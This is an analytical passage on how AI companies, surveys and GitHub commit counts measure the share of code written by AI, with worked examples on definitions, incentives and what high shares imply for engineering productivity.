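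The wording is also ambiguous. Code "written using Codex" could be code that Codex produced or code that an engineer wrote with its help. The Outlook Business headline changed this to "Codex writes", which allows only the first reading. The figure might also exclude code from other AI tools, in which case the total AI share would be higher. Still, Misra was clearly talking about OpenAI's code, so his figure for May 2026 is a better company-wide figure to cite than Brockman's for December 2025, as long as the citation keeps the word "using".

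## Anthropic's several figures for its own code

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by publishing a company-wide figure with a note on how it counts. Its leaders and engineers have also given figures from 70% to 100%, and an outside researcher estimated about 50%. Most of these figures are compatible because they cover different code at different times.

### The measured figure from June 2026

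Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude had authored more than 80% of the code the company merged. A note near the end defines the figure as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Production code is the code that a company's products and systems run on, so the total leaves out throwaway scripts and experiments that nobody merges.

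The same note mentions that Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a higher estimate, that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, including scripts and experimental code. AI companies produce a lot of such code, and it is probably easier to leave to Claude because a script that draws one chart, for example, doesn't have to be maintained.

If Claude wrote exactly 80 of every 100 merged lines and all of the scripts and experiments, its overall share would be 90% if there were as many lines of scripts and experiments as merged lines (180 of 200). If it wrote 95% of the scripts and experiments, there would have to be twice as many lines of them as merged lines (270 of 300). Either amount is believable at a research company, but the note doesn't include a count.

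Anthropic calls the 80% conservative for two other reasons. Its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that people didn't write by hand. Suppose that out of 100 merged lines, the system credits 80 to Claude and misses another 3, while conventional generators produce 8 and people write 9. Leaving out the 8 generated lines, Claude wrote 83 of the remaining 92, or about 90%. So the leaders' estimate could be right even for merged code alone.

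A rough check supports this. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, when Claude wrote very little. If engineers still typed as many lines as in 2024, those lines would make up an eighth of the new total, or 12.5%. If the share not credited to Claude were larger than that, the excess would have to be generated code or Claude's uncredited lines.

Both of the errors Anthropic names make the figure too low, though, and the note lists none that would make it too high. An agent that moves or reformats a person's code could get credit for writing it. The figure is "conservative" only if such errors are smaller than the ones Anthropic names.

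News coverage soon made the figure less clear. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* put the leaders' estimate in the headline and the measured share in the text. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected a post that had reported the share of code as a share of engineers. The two shares can differ widely when a few heavy users produce most of the AI code.

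### Amodei's forecast of 90%

The leaders' estimate goes back to a forecast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. He said that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reprinted his words a year later and judged that he had been wrong only in oversimplifying.

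Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. The Information took the forecast to be about all code everywhere and, after six months, asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence for the exact numbers, but both are far below 90%. The founder of an AI startup applied a looser criterion to a smaller body of code, telling The Information that 90% would not be surprising for frontend code, the part of a website or app that users interact with, if AI had written it or drafted it "in some way".

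In September 2025 Amodei put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changes "many teams" to "most teams" in the text and omits the qualification from the headline.

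Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes Amodei as saying that engineers can focus on "the 10% that's editing the code" or on writing the hardest 10%. Taken literally, this counts people's edits as part of the human share. But he was explaining why Anthropic still needed as many engineers, and probably wasn't defining a measure.

### Greenblatt's estimate of 50%

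Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed Amodei's claim that October in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

Greenblatt took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, which he considered the charitable reading. He counted code from the sort of work that employees do or might have done, probably as measured by what they commit to the relevant projects. This excludes code that AI models produce during training, and probably scripts that nobody merges. It includes code that people would never have got round to writing, as long as it is the kind they might have written.

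Greenblatt then considered Amodei's actual claim, that Claude writes 90% of the code on many teams. If Claude writes less on the other teams, the company-wide share is probably below 90%. Greenblatt thought only a minority of teams had reached 90%, and that the share of merged lines across Anthropic was "more like 50%". For example, if three of ten teams were at 90% and all ten merged equal amounts, the other seven would have to average about 33% for the total to be 50%.

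Greenblatt accepted that the share would be higher, "probably closer to 90% than 50%", if it counted any code that was at all useful, including scripts run once. But he doubted that most people would understand Amodei that way. Anthropic drew the same distinction in its note eight months later.

Greenblatt based the 50% figure on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers could not check it. Another employee had claimed at a conference that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, which Greenblatt called "straightforwardly false".

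Anthropic's later data favour Greenblatt. The company puts Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. Linear growth from 3% to 80% over those fifteen months would give 44% in October 2025. The growth was surely not linear, but a share of 90% in October would mean that the share had probably fallen by May, even as Anthropic's models improved and its engineers used them more.

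Greenblatt expected Anthropic to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after the forecast. He also argued that Amodei had an incentive to imply that the forecast had come true, and that Anthropic should publish the number somewhere more official and explain how it was measured.

### What the replies added

Greenblatt also posted *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* on the forum LessWrong, where the most useful objection was that people produce more of any kind of code that a tool makes easier to write. If engineers keep writing 100 lines a day while Claude adds 900 lines of tests and plotting scripts that nobody would have written before, AI's share is 90%, although people write as much as ever. Greenblatt's definition already allowed for this, since it counts extra work that people might have done. The objection doesn't make the percentage wrong,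 but it is a reason not to read it as the share of human work that AI has replaced.

Another reader had seen many small changes in which tests, comments and cautious error handling took up five times as many lines as the code that did the job. If a person writes the 20 lines that matter and AI writes the 100 around them, AI's share is 83%. (The same reader thought the extra lines had some value.)

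A developer with over twenty years of experience thought even 50% was too high, unless much of the code was unnecessary. He or she described what looked like AI-generated code in which three quarters of the entry points for other programs went unused. But unused lines still count once somebody merges them, so this example casts more doubt on the code's value than on Greenblatt's estimate.

One reader reported that an Anthropic employee thought 90% "wasn't crazy" and said something like "most of the work happens in the remaining 10%". The remark is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the employee meant merged code. It would also fit a situation where the share of AI-written code varies widely between projects. Another reader gave the example of nine simple web apps written entirely by AI and one hand-written codebase for the most valuable algorithms.

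In a later reply, a reader cited a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work, while most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. The reader thought this mostly supported Greenblatt, but it supports him only weakly, because a share of work can't be converted into a share of lines of code.

### One engineer's 100% and the company's 70–90%

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its development, gave a figure of "pretty much 100%". The claim is firmest for his own work. Nolan reports that Cherny credited AI with 100% of his code and had written none himself for more than two months. According to Tech Newsday, Claude wrote every line he shipped in December 2025.

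Nolan's article opens with the broader claim that Anthropic's engineers no longer write the code behind their products. Cherny's example can't support that, because one engineer at 100% is little evidence of the average, and the person who built a coding agent is likely to be among its heaviest users. In June, Anthropic quoted an unnamed employee as not having written any code for about five months, but that is also only one person's experience.

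Anthropic's own company-wide figure that January was lower. When it announced contribution metrics for customers, the company said that 70–90% of its code was written "with Claude Code assistance." Assistance is a looser criterion than authorship, but the figure doesn't count help from Claude outside Claude Code. The range could reflect differences between teams or uncertainty about the total.

"Assistance" has since become an even less useful criterion at Anthropic because an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone merges them. Claude therefore plays some part even in changes that a person typed entirely.

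### The share-offering documents

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and amended the filing on November 2, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). An article on the first filing was headlined *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude". *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports more precisely, from the amended filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September.

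A contribution could be a line, a commit or a whole change. The filing also compares the volume of code engineers contribute per day with that in 2024, which suggests that Anthropic measures contributions by amount of code. If so, the September figure may be an update of the May figure.

Even then, the size of the increase is unknown, because "more than 80%" and "more than 90%" are both minimums. The share could have risen from 89% to 91% or from 81% to 99%. A rise of around ten points is a reasonable guess, since a company at 89% in May would probably have said "almost 90%".

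If September's contributions are merged lines, Anthropic passed 90% within eighteen months of Amodei's forecast. It may have done so earlier, particularly if generated code is excluded. But the published data don't show that it happened within three to six months, or even within Greenblatt's nine to fifteen months.

In September, Anthropic published another percentage, for its AI research and development rather than its code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of that research and development.

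### Differences of definition and real growth

| Period | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Code merged at Anthropic |
| March 2025 | 90% in three to six months | "The code", with no owner specified (forecast) |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic (Amodei) |
| October 2025 | 90% | Code on "many teams" at Anthropic (Amodei) |
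| October 2025 | About 50% | Lines merged across Anthropic (Greenblatt) |
| January 2026 | 100% | Cherny's own code |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Anthropic's code written "with Claude Code assistance" |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production |
| June 2026 | 90% or more | Anthropic's code, including scripts and experiments (leaders' estimate) |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to Anthropic's code |

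The rows for merged code show the growth most clearly. Claude's share rose from almost nothing to roughly half, and then to more than 80%, in about fifteen months. The figure of roughly half is an outsider's estimate, but the other two come from Anthropic and are enough to show that the increase was very large.

Different definitions explain most of the difference between figures from the same time. In October 2025, Greenblatt thought that counting scripts and other useful code along with merged code would raise AI's share from about 50% to somewhere nearer 90%. By May 2026, counting the additional code raised the share from just over 80% to 90% or more. The definition matters less now because people write fewer of the merged lines, which leaves less room for the share to rise.

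Comparing figures from different rows gives wrong trends. Going from Amodei's 90% in October to the 80% in May would suggest that Claude was writing less of Anthropic's code. Going from Greenblatt's 50% to the leaders' 90% would suggest a rise of 40 points, but about 10 of those may come from including the scripts.

### How many of the five questions Anthropic answers

Anthropic's June figure clearly answers two of the five questions: the unit is lines, and the company counts them at the merge.

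The total used for Anthropic's May 2026 figure is mostly clear. It is all lines merged to production, including auto-generated code, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether documentation, settings files or imported libraries count. It is also clear whose code the figure covers. The period is slightly vague, because "As of May 2026" probably means the whole month but could mean a shorter period.

Anthropic's phrase "can be attributed to Claude" leaves unclear how lines are attributed. The method might use signatures on commits, records of coding sessions or both. Anthropic has published matching rules for the dashboard it sells, but its own figure can't follow them exactly, because the dashboard excludes several kinds of generated files that the June total seems to include.

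The treatment of edited lines could affect the figure most. Suppose Claude drafts 85 of every 100 merged lines and engineers correct something in 15 of those 85. Claude's share is 85% if corrected lines still count as Claude's, but 70% if any correction makes a line count as a person's, which would be too low for Anthropic to have reported "more than 80%".

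## Other firms, surveys and why the figures do not line up

Anthropic states what unit its June figure counts and at what stage, but most other companies state neither. The Meta number that often appears beside Google's 75% is a share of engineers, not of code.

### Meta's target

In March 2026 Business Insider reported on leaked documents that set out Meta's internal goals for using AI. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* quotes the best-known goal, which is that in the first half of 2026, 65% of engineers in the company's creation organization should write "more than 75% of their committed code using AI".

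People Matters opened its report with "as much as 75%", which turns a minimum into a maximum. People Matters also describes the organization as responsible for Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger, while The Week's *How aggressive is Mark Zuckerberg's AI native push for Meta* (2026) describes the organization's work as "core creative experiences", so it is unclear how much of Meta's code the goal covers.

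The target counts people who pass a threshold, so a firm could meet it with a wide range of AI shares of its code. Suppose a firm has 1,000 engineers who each write the same amount of code, and exactly 650 pass the threshold. The firm-wide AI share is lowest, at about 49% (0.65 × 75%), if those 650 are barely above 75% and the other 350 never use AI. It is highest, at about 91% (65% + 0.35 × 75%), if the 650 use AI for all their code and the other 350 are at exactly 75%.

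The range shifts if some engineers write more code than others:

| How much code each engineer writes | Lowest AI share | Highest AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes the same amount | 49% | 91% |
| Those who meet the target write five times as much | 68% | 98% |
| Those who miss the target write five times as much | 20% | 82% |

A target like this can rank firms in the wrong order. If every engineer used AI for exactly 75% of their code, the firm's AI share would be 75% and nobody would meet the target, yet a firm with an AI share of 49% could meet it.

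Other goals in the documents use different units. One is for 80% of mid-level and senior engineers to adopt AI tools, and another is set at 55% of code changes. The Scalable Machine Learning organization had a goal of 50% to 80% "AI-assisted code" for February 2026. A senior engineering manager wrote about that goal, "We are not tracking this via metrics." These numbers are all goals rather than results, so they should not be quoted as Meta's AI share.

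### Snap and Microsoft

Snap, the maker of Snapchat, gave investors a figure on April 15, 2026, a week before Pichai gave his. Quartr's *Snap (SNAP) Investor presentation summary* (2026) says AI generated "Over 65% of new code". By May 1, a Fortune article by Rogelberg (2026), *Snap CEO praises AI for writing two-thirds of the company’s code*, was describing this as "two-thirds of the company's code". Without the word "new", the claim covers all the code in the app.

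The original wording of Microsoft's best-known figure has this problem. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's CEO reveals that AI writes up to 30% of its code* quotes chief executive Satya Nadella's April 2025 estimate of "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today". (A repo, or repository, stores a project's code and its history.) Nadella added that some projects were probably "all written by software".

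Taken literally, the first part of Nadella's statement covers all the code Microsoft keeps, including decades of Windows and Office. AI could hardly have written a fifth of that by April 2025, so he probably meant new code or the repositories of certain projects. "Written by software" is also broader than "written by AI", since conventional code generators are software too. Tom's Hardware reported "up to 30%" in its headline but "one-third" in its text, although Nadella's highest figure was 30%.

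On Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call, Nadella gave a figure for customers of GitHub, which Microsoft owns: "one in three pull requests on GitHub now involves an agent" (Microsoft, 2026). An agent that only reviewed a person's code might count as involved. For the following quarter, AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* summarizes management as saying that agents opened more than a third of pull requests, a stricter criterion. Either Microsoft changed its measure or somebody paraphrased it loosely.

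Writing a third of pull requests does not necessarily mean writing a third of the code. In the projects that Rahman and colleagues followed, agents' changes were smaller than people's. With the same difference in size, agents that made a third of the changes would add 24% of the lines.

### What people estimate in surveys

Surveys cover companies that publish no figures, but the answers are estimates. Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers, and 979 of them answered its question about AI's share of their code, according to EconoTimes. On average, those 979 estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025.

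Everyone in Sonar's sample had used AI at work in the year before the survey, so the average leaves out developers who don't use it. If a tenth of all developers had used no AI and the rest matched the sample, the average would be 38%. Sonar's average also gives each person's percentage equal weight, so a manager who wrote fifty lines all year counts as much as a full-time programmer.

Hanover Research surveyed 200 US technology decision-makers about their whole organizations for New Relic, which sells software for monitoring other software. Most worked at larger companies that already used AI in software engineering. New Relic released the results on June 10, 2026. The main result was that 67% of respondents put the share of weekly code output "generated or significantly refactored by AI" between 51% and 75%.

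The 67% is a share of managers, like the 65% in Meta's target. If the other third could have given any answer from 0% to 100%, the average answer was between 34% and 83%.

*AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports on the 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes code editors. According to the survey, 47% of new code is AI-generated and 90% of developers use coding agents every week. The article doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of respondents. Its summary for search engines changes "AI-generated" to "fully AI-generated", which would exclude code that a person had edited. The "all" in the title is also too strong, because a survey can only describe the code of the people who answered.

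### Signatures on public code

Counts of code signed by AI agents on GitHub do not depend on company statements or people's memories. But they miss private projects, where most companies keep their code, and any code from agents that leave no signature.

The developer Paul Kinlan counted public commits by week. His figures, reproduced in Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits*, show that Claude Code's commits rose from 180,000 (0.7% of all public commits) in the week of September 29, 2025 to 2.6 million (4.5%) in the week of March 16, 2026. All AI coding tools together accounted for roughly 5%. The number of other commits doubled in the same period, and some of that growth presumably came from AI tools that didn't label their commits.

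The share is much higher for pull requests. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) checked 1,990 of the most recent public pull requests in late November 2026 and found an agent's mark on 17.8%. Excluding the 7.4% made by update bots, the share was about 19%.

But two months earlier, the same organization had reported nearly twice that share. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) gives 32.5% for its sample through September 27, and the December report gives 30.1% for October across 32 programming languages. Chance can't explain the drop, because a random sample of 1,990 is usually accurate to within two percentage points, and a full count of one day's pull requests gave 17.5% for Claude Code alone. Claude Code's weekly count also rose by 19% in the four weeks to late November, so the total number of pull requests would have had to grow enormously for agents' share to fall so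 far. A change in how Amplifying samples pull requests or detects agents seems at least as likely.

Counting projects gives a different result from counting commits. Robbes and colleagues estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 21, 2026. A month later, Kinlan could attribute only about 5% of public commits to AI tools. Both figures could easily be right, since a project can adopt an agent and still use it for only a few commits.

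### The figures side by side

The columns of this table correspond to the five questions about any AI share. The OpenAI row uses the figure Pragya Misra gave in May, because Brockman's 80% was probably not a measurement of the company's code.

| Figure | Unit | What counts as AI-written | Total | Stage | Whose code, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 75% | not stated | "AI generated" | all new code | not stated | Google, April 2026 |
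| OpenAI, "almost 80%" | not stated | "written using Codex" | "code at OpenAI" | not stated | OpenAI, May 2026 |
| Anthropic, over 80% | lines | attributable to Claude, method not stated | all merged production code | merge | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Meta target, 65% of engineers above 75% | engineers; unit of code not stated | written "using AI" | each engineer's code | commit | creation organization, first half of 2026 |
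| Snap, over 65% | not stated | generated by AI | new code | not stated | Snap, period not stated (published April 2026) |
| Microsoft, 20–30% | not stated | "written by software" | code in its repositories | not stated | Microsoft, April 2025 |
| GitHub, one in three | pull requests | "involves an agent" | pull requests on GitHub | not stated | GitHub's users, July 2026 |
| Sonar survey, 42% | not stated | "generated or significantly assisted" | each respondent's code | committed or contributed | 979 respondents, 2025 |
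| New Relic survey, 67% of managers at 51–75% | managers; unit of code not stated | generated or significantly refactored | weekly code output | not stated | 200 managers' organizations, published June 2026 |
| JetBrains survey, 47% | not stated | AI-generated | new code | not stated | respondents, 2026 |
| Kinlan, about 5% | commits | identifiable as from an AI tool | all public commits | commit | public GitHub, one week in March 2026 |
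| Khosravani and Mockus, 6.7% | commits | any of several traces | commits in projects with some AI use, without bots | commit | open-source projects, March 2026 |
| Amplifying, 17.8% | pull requests | carries an agent's mark | 1,990 recent pull requests | after opening | public GitHub, late November 2026 |

The outside counts of public code have the clearest definitions, but they cover code that the companies' figures mostly leave out.

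### Which pairs can be compared

Kinlan's 5% and the 6.7% from Khosravani and Mockus match most closely. Both measure the share of commits in the same month that carried traces left by AI tools. The second is higher, as expected, because it is a share of a narrower total. The figures are close enough to suggest that roughly one public commit in twenty carried a visible AI trace that March.

GitHub's one in three and Amplifying's 17.8% are both shares of pull requests, so they can usefully be compared, though GitHub can also see private projects. GitHub's figure might be higher because companies use agents more than hobbyists do, or because GitHub can identify agents from its own records when their public marks are missing. But Amplifying's earlier figure of 32.5% was almost the same as GitHub's, so the gap may come from how Amplifying counts rather than from private projects.

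Of the companies, Google and Snap use the most similar wording. Both describe new code that AI generated, and they published their figures a week apart. But neither gives a unit, and the invented team's AI share ranged from 25% to 86% depending on the unit. The ten-point gap between Google and Snap therefore doesn't show that Google's engineers rely on AI more.

OpenAI's "almost 80%" and Anthropic's "more than 80%" are a poor match even though both describe May 2026, because Misra's phrase "written using Codex" may be looser than Anthropic's criterion. A fairer comparison would be with Anthropic's January figure of 70–90% of code written "with Claude Code assistance". Both figures cover a single tool and allow for shared authorship, though they are four months apart.

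Microsoft's 20–30% and Google's "well over 30%" both date from April 2025. Microsoft's figure describes the code in its repositories, while Google's describes the code its engineers were checking in, so comparing them doesn't show which company was ahead.

The difference between Sonar's 42% for 2025 and JetBrains' 47% for 2026 is not a reliable measure of growth across the industry, because the two companies surveyed different people and Sonar's figure includes code that AI only assisted. Sonar's respondents expected an average of 55% for 2026 and 65% for 2027. If they were right, a second Sonar survey would show faster growth than the five-point difference between Sonar's and JetBrains' figures.

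Meta's target and New Relic's 67% are shares of people, so they can't be compared with any of the other rows. Converting them to shares of code would require knowing how much of the code each person contributes and how far each person is from the threshold.

### Differences that remain under one definition

Even if every company published the AI-written share of lines in merged changes and counted edited lines the same way, the results would still depend on what each company builds.

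New projects are usually easier for agents because there is no old code to work around. Two firms whose engineers use AI in the same way can therefore have different AI shares. If AI writes 90% of the lines in new projects and 50% in old ones at both firms, the one that adds 70% of its lines to new projects has an AI share of 78%, and the one that adds 20% has a share of 58%.

The AI share also varies by programming language. Nadella said in April 2025 that Microsoft was getting better results from AI in Python than in C++. In Amplifying's October data, agents had marked 42.6% of public pull requests in Swift, a language for Apple devices, but only 16.3% in Vue, used for websites. These differences can change quickly. Agents' work grew fastest in C++ between August and October, by 309%, so a firm with a lot of C++ may have had a low AI share in 2025 for reasons that no longer apply.

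The amount of test code a firm has can also affect its AI share. If AI writes 95% of test code and 60% of product code, the share is 78% at a firm with equal amounts of each, and 67% at a firm with one line of tests for every four lines of product code. Agents also differ in how often they write tests. Amplifying found that 69.2% of Codex's merged pull requests touched a test file, compared with 47.5% of Claude Code's. Switching agents could therefore change a firm's AI share, depending on how many lines those tests contain.

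At research companies, the share also depends on whether researchers merge the scripts they write for experiments. One AI company may ask researchers to merge the code for each experiment so that colleagues can repeat it, while another lets them delete it. If AI wrote 70 of every 100 merged product lines at both companies, and the first also merged 50 lines of entirely AI-written scripts for every 100 product lines, its share would be 80% instead of 70%. Counting only merged code doesn't remove this difference, because companies can still have different rules about which scripts to merge.

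### Who gains from a high figure

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell coding tools, so a high figure for their own code works as an advertisement. Pichai gave the 75% figure to an audience of cloud customers. Microsoft introduced usage-based billing for Copilot in the quarter before its July call, and Copilot's revenue grew by more than 60% from the previous quarter. When customers pay by use, a seller gains more from persuading them that agents are now normal than it would under a fixed subscription.

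Survey sponsors can also benefit from high figures. Sonar sells software that checks code for faults, so it gains if companies believe they have a lot of AI code to check. New Relic sells monitoring software to a similar market.

Snap doesn't sell coding tools, but it announced its figure on the day it cut about 1,000 jobs, including 16% of its full-time staff. Its investor presentation included both the AI share and an estimate of more than $500 million in annual savings. A high AI share helps persuade investors that a smaller staff can do the same work. The chief executive's memo to employees, *Organizational Changes at Snap* (Spiegel, 2026), credits AI with reducing repetitive work but doesn't include the percentage.

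Company targets for AI use can raise the share of code written by AI. According to The Daily Star's *Meta tracks employee AI usage with 'games'*, Meta's Reality Labs division aimed for more than 75% AI adoption, and employees could earn badges in a voluntary game called Level Up. The same article describes Microsoft as trying to link AI use to performance reviews. An engineer under such pressure might ask an agent for a one-line correction that would be quicker to type, or keep a long generated draft when a shorter one would do. The AI share would rise and the log would be accurate, but the company would learn little about how useful the tool was.

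These incentives don't show that any figure is false. Anthropic had a strong reason to publish its leaders' 90%, but it also published the lower measured share beside it. The incentives more likely affect which definition a company chooses, since a company that has calculated its AI share in several legitimate ways can publish the highest result.

### Trends within one company

A company's own figures can still show a trend if its method stays fixed. For example, a company whose system always misses a fifth of the lines that AI writes will report a rise from 40% to 60% when the true share rises from 50% to 75%. Both reported numbers are too low and the increase is too small, but the direction is right.

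Google's rise from 50% to 75% is easier to trust than any comparison between Google and Snap, because Pichai gave both numbers together and the company's product mix and incentives probably changed little in half a year. Kinlan's counts for Claude Code also show a convincing trend, because an increase from 180,000 to 2.6 million weekly commits is too large for small errors to explain.

But a fixed method gives a reliable trend only if it consistently detects about the same proportion of AI code. According to Amplifying, Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026, then roughly a million a month that spring. Counting signatures throughout that period would have shown a huge rise in Cursor's work, when the main change was that Cursor had begun to sign it.

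Signatures can also disappear. Amplifying's weekly count for Google's agent Jules fell from 27,021 pull requests in late October 2026 to 9 in late November, and its count for Copilot's agent fell from 12,966 to 170. It is more likely that both agents changed how they mark their work than that two large companies' agents lost almost all their users in the same month. Amplifying, however, describes Copilot's decline as real because it uses exact counts from the agent's own account.

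## What a high AI share says about output and human work

If AI writes 80% of a company's code, it is tempting to conclude that AI does 80% of the work, or that each engineer now produces five times as much. The five comes from assuming that people still write as many lines as they did before AI. If those lines are now only a fifth of the total, the total must have grown fivefold. In general:

growth in total lines = (human lines now ÷ human lines before) ÷ (1 − AI share)

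With an AI share of 80%, if people write as many lines as before, the company produces five times as much code as it used to. If they write half as many, it produces 2.5 times as much, and if they write a fifth as many, it produces the same amount.

Even a real fivefold rise in code would mean a fivefold rise in output only under three premises:

1. People would otherwise have written the same code by hand.
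2. Every line is worth the same.
3. Writing code is the whole job.

The claim that AI does 80% of the work depends on them too.

### If typing code takes 30% of the week

The third premise is false for almost every engineer. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them (30%) typing code. The other 28 go to design, meetings, reading code, reviewing colleagues' changes and looking for bugs. If AI removes 80% of the typing time, it saves 9.6 hours, so the same work takes 30.4 hours, or 76% of the week. An engineer who fills the saved time with the same mix of work produces about 32% more (1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.32).

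The 30% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of the week spent typing code | Work left after AI removes 80% of the typing | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 88% | 14% |
| 30% | 76% | 32% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 100% | 20% | 400% |

Only the last row gives the fivefold increase. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part used to take. Anthropic cites the law in describing how human code review became a new bottleneck as its engineers produced more code.

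Faster typing alone can raise the engineer's output by at most a third, and by less if AI's code creates new work. If checking that code takes 4 hours a week, output rises by only 16%. But agents also run tests and look for bugs, so they can save time in the other 28 hours. If AI removed a quarter of those hours and created no extra checking, output would rise by 71%.

### What happened when engineers adopted AI tools

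Google's tools team did not treat its AI share as a measure of productivity. Tabachnyk and colleagues call FCML, the share of characters that comes from code completion, a "proxy". They studied productivity separately by looking at Transform Code, the tool that edits selected code on request. They compared about 36,000 developers who started using it during 2024 with about 18,000 who had not started by December.

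The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's output changed. If adopters went from 10 code changes a month to 13 while the others went from 9 to 10, the tool's estimated effect would be 2 additional changes a month, the adopters' increase of 3 minus the others' increase of 1. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as role, seniority, programming language and the usual size of a developer's code changes.

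Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes per month than they would have without the tool (95% confidence interval, 15.9% to 19.0%). The effect was largest in the first two months, perhaps because the tool was new and exciting, but it stayed positive afterwards.

The source of the gain is less clear. Hands-on coding time per change, adjusted for the size of the change, did not differ significantly. Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes, so they probably spent about 17.5% more time coding. They might have saved that time elsewhere, but their searches for information outside the editor became only 3.6% shorter. They might also have started using the tool just as they began a period of heavy coding, and would have submitted more changes anyway. Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they got similar results after excluding developers whose coding time had changed a lot.

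The study counts changes, and more changes do not necessarily mean more finished products. Chen and Stratton followed the work further, from lines of code to completed tasks, in their data on 718 firms. The August 2026 version of their paper covers January 2021 to March 2026 and estimates these effects of adopting AI tools:

| Measure | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
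| Lines added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | no significant change | no significant change |

The last row counts tasks completed in Jira, a program that teams use to track their work. A task counts as complete once its code is in use. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed tasks, well below the 30% increase in lines of code. Tasks could have become larger, which would hide some growth, but the researchers found no sign of this when they predicted how long each task would take an engineer. They attribute the gap to slower code review.

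The paper does not estimate AI's share of the code, and these results are compatible with a very high share. Suppose a firm used to produce 100 lines of code a day and now produces 130, of which AI writes 104 and people write 26. AI's share is 80% and the firm produces 30% more code, but it may be completing hardly any more tasks than before.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but their estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. If AI had taken over 80% of the work, these firms might have needed far fewer people.

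These are averages across whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools, and the data end before the agents of spring 2026. A company that relies on agents for nearly everything could have gained much more.

### Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code

Anthropic, the best-documented company of that kind, calls its eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024 "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

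Its own examples also cast doubt on the first premise, that people would otherwise have written the same code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Counting the fixes as four years of output would exaggerate their value, since Anthropic had evidently not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. But they had some value, which a count of human work replaced would omit.

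Anthropic's staff gave a lower estimate of their productivity when asked to count only projects they would have worked on anyway. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much on those projects as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

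### Kwa's estimate and the disagreement at METR

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and their effects, tried to estimate the "researcher uplift" implied by the eightfold rise. An uplift of two means that AI is as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything they do.

The calculation for the 40-hour week can't explain Anthropic's figure, because it assumes a fixed mix of coding and other work. If coding took half the week, even instant coding could only double the amount of code before the other half became the limit. An eightfold rise means that the mix has changed, so Kwa uses a standard economic formula that allows for this:

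research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If AI doesn't speed up their other work, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The formula assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa tests this assumption by varying the elasticity, which is low when extra code is of little use without more ideas and analysis, and high when code can replace them.

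| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

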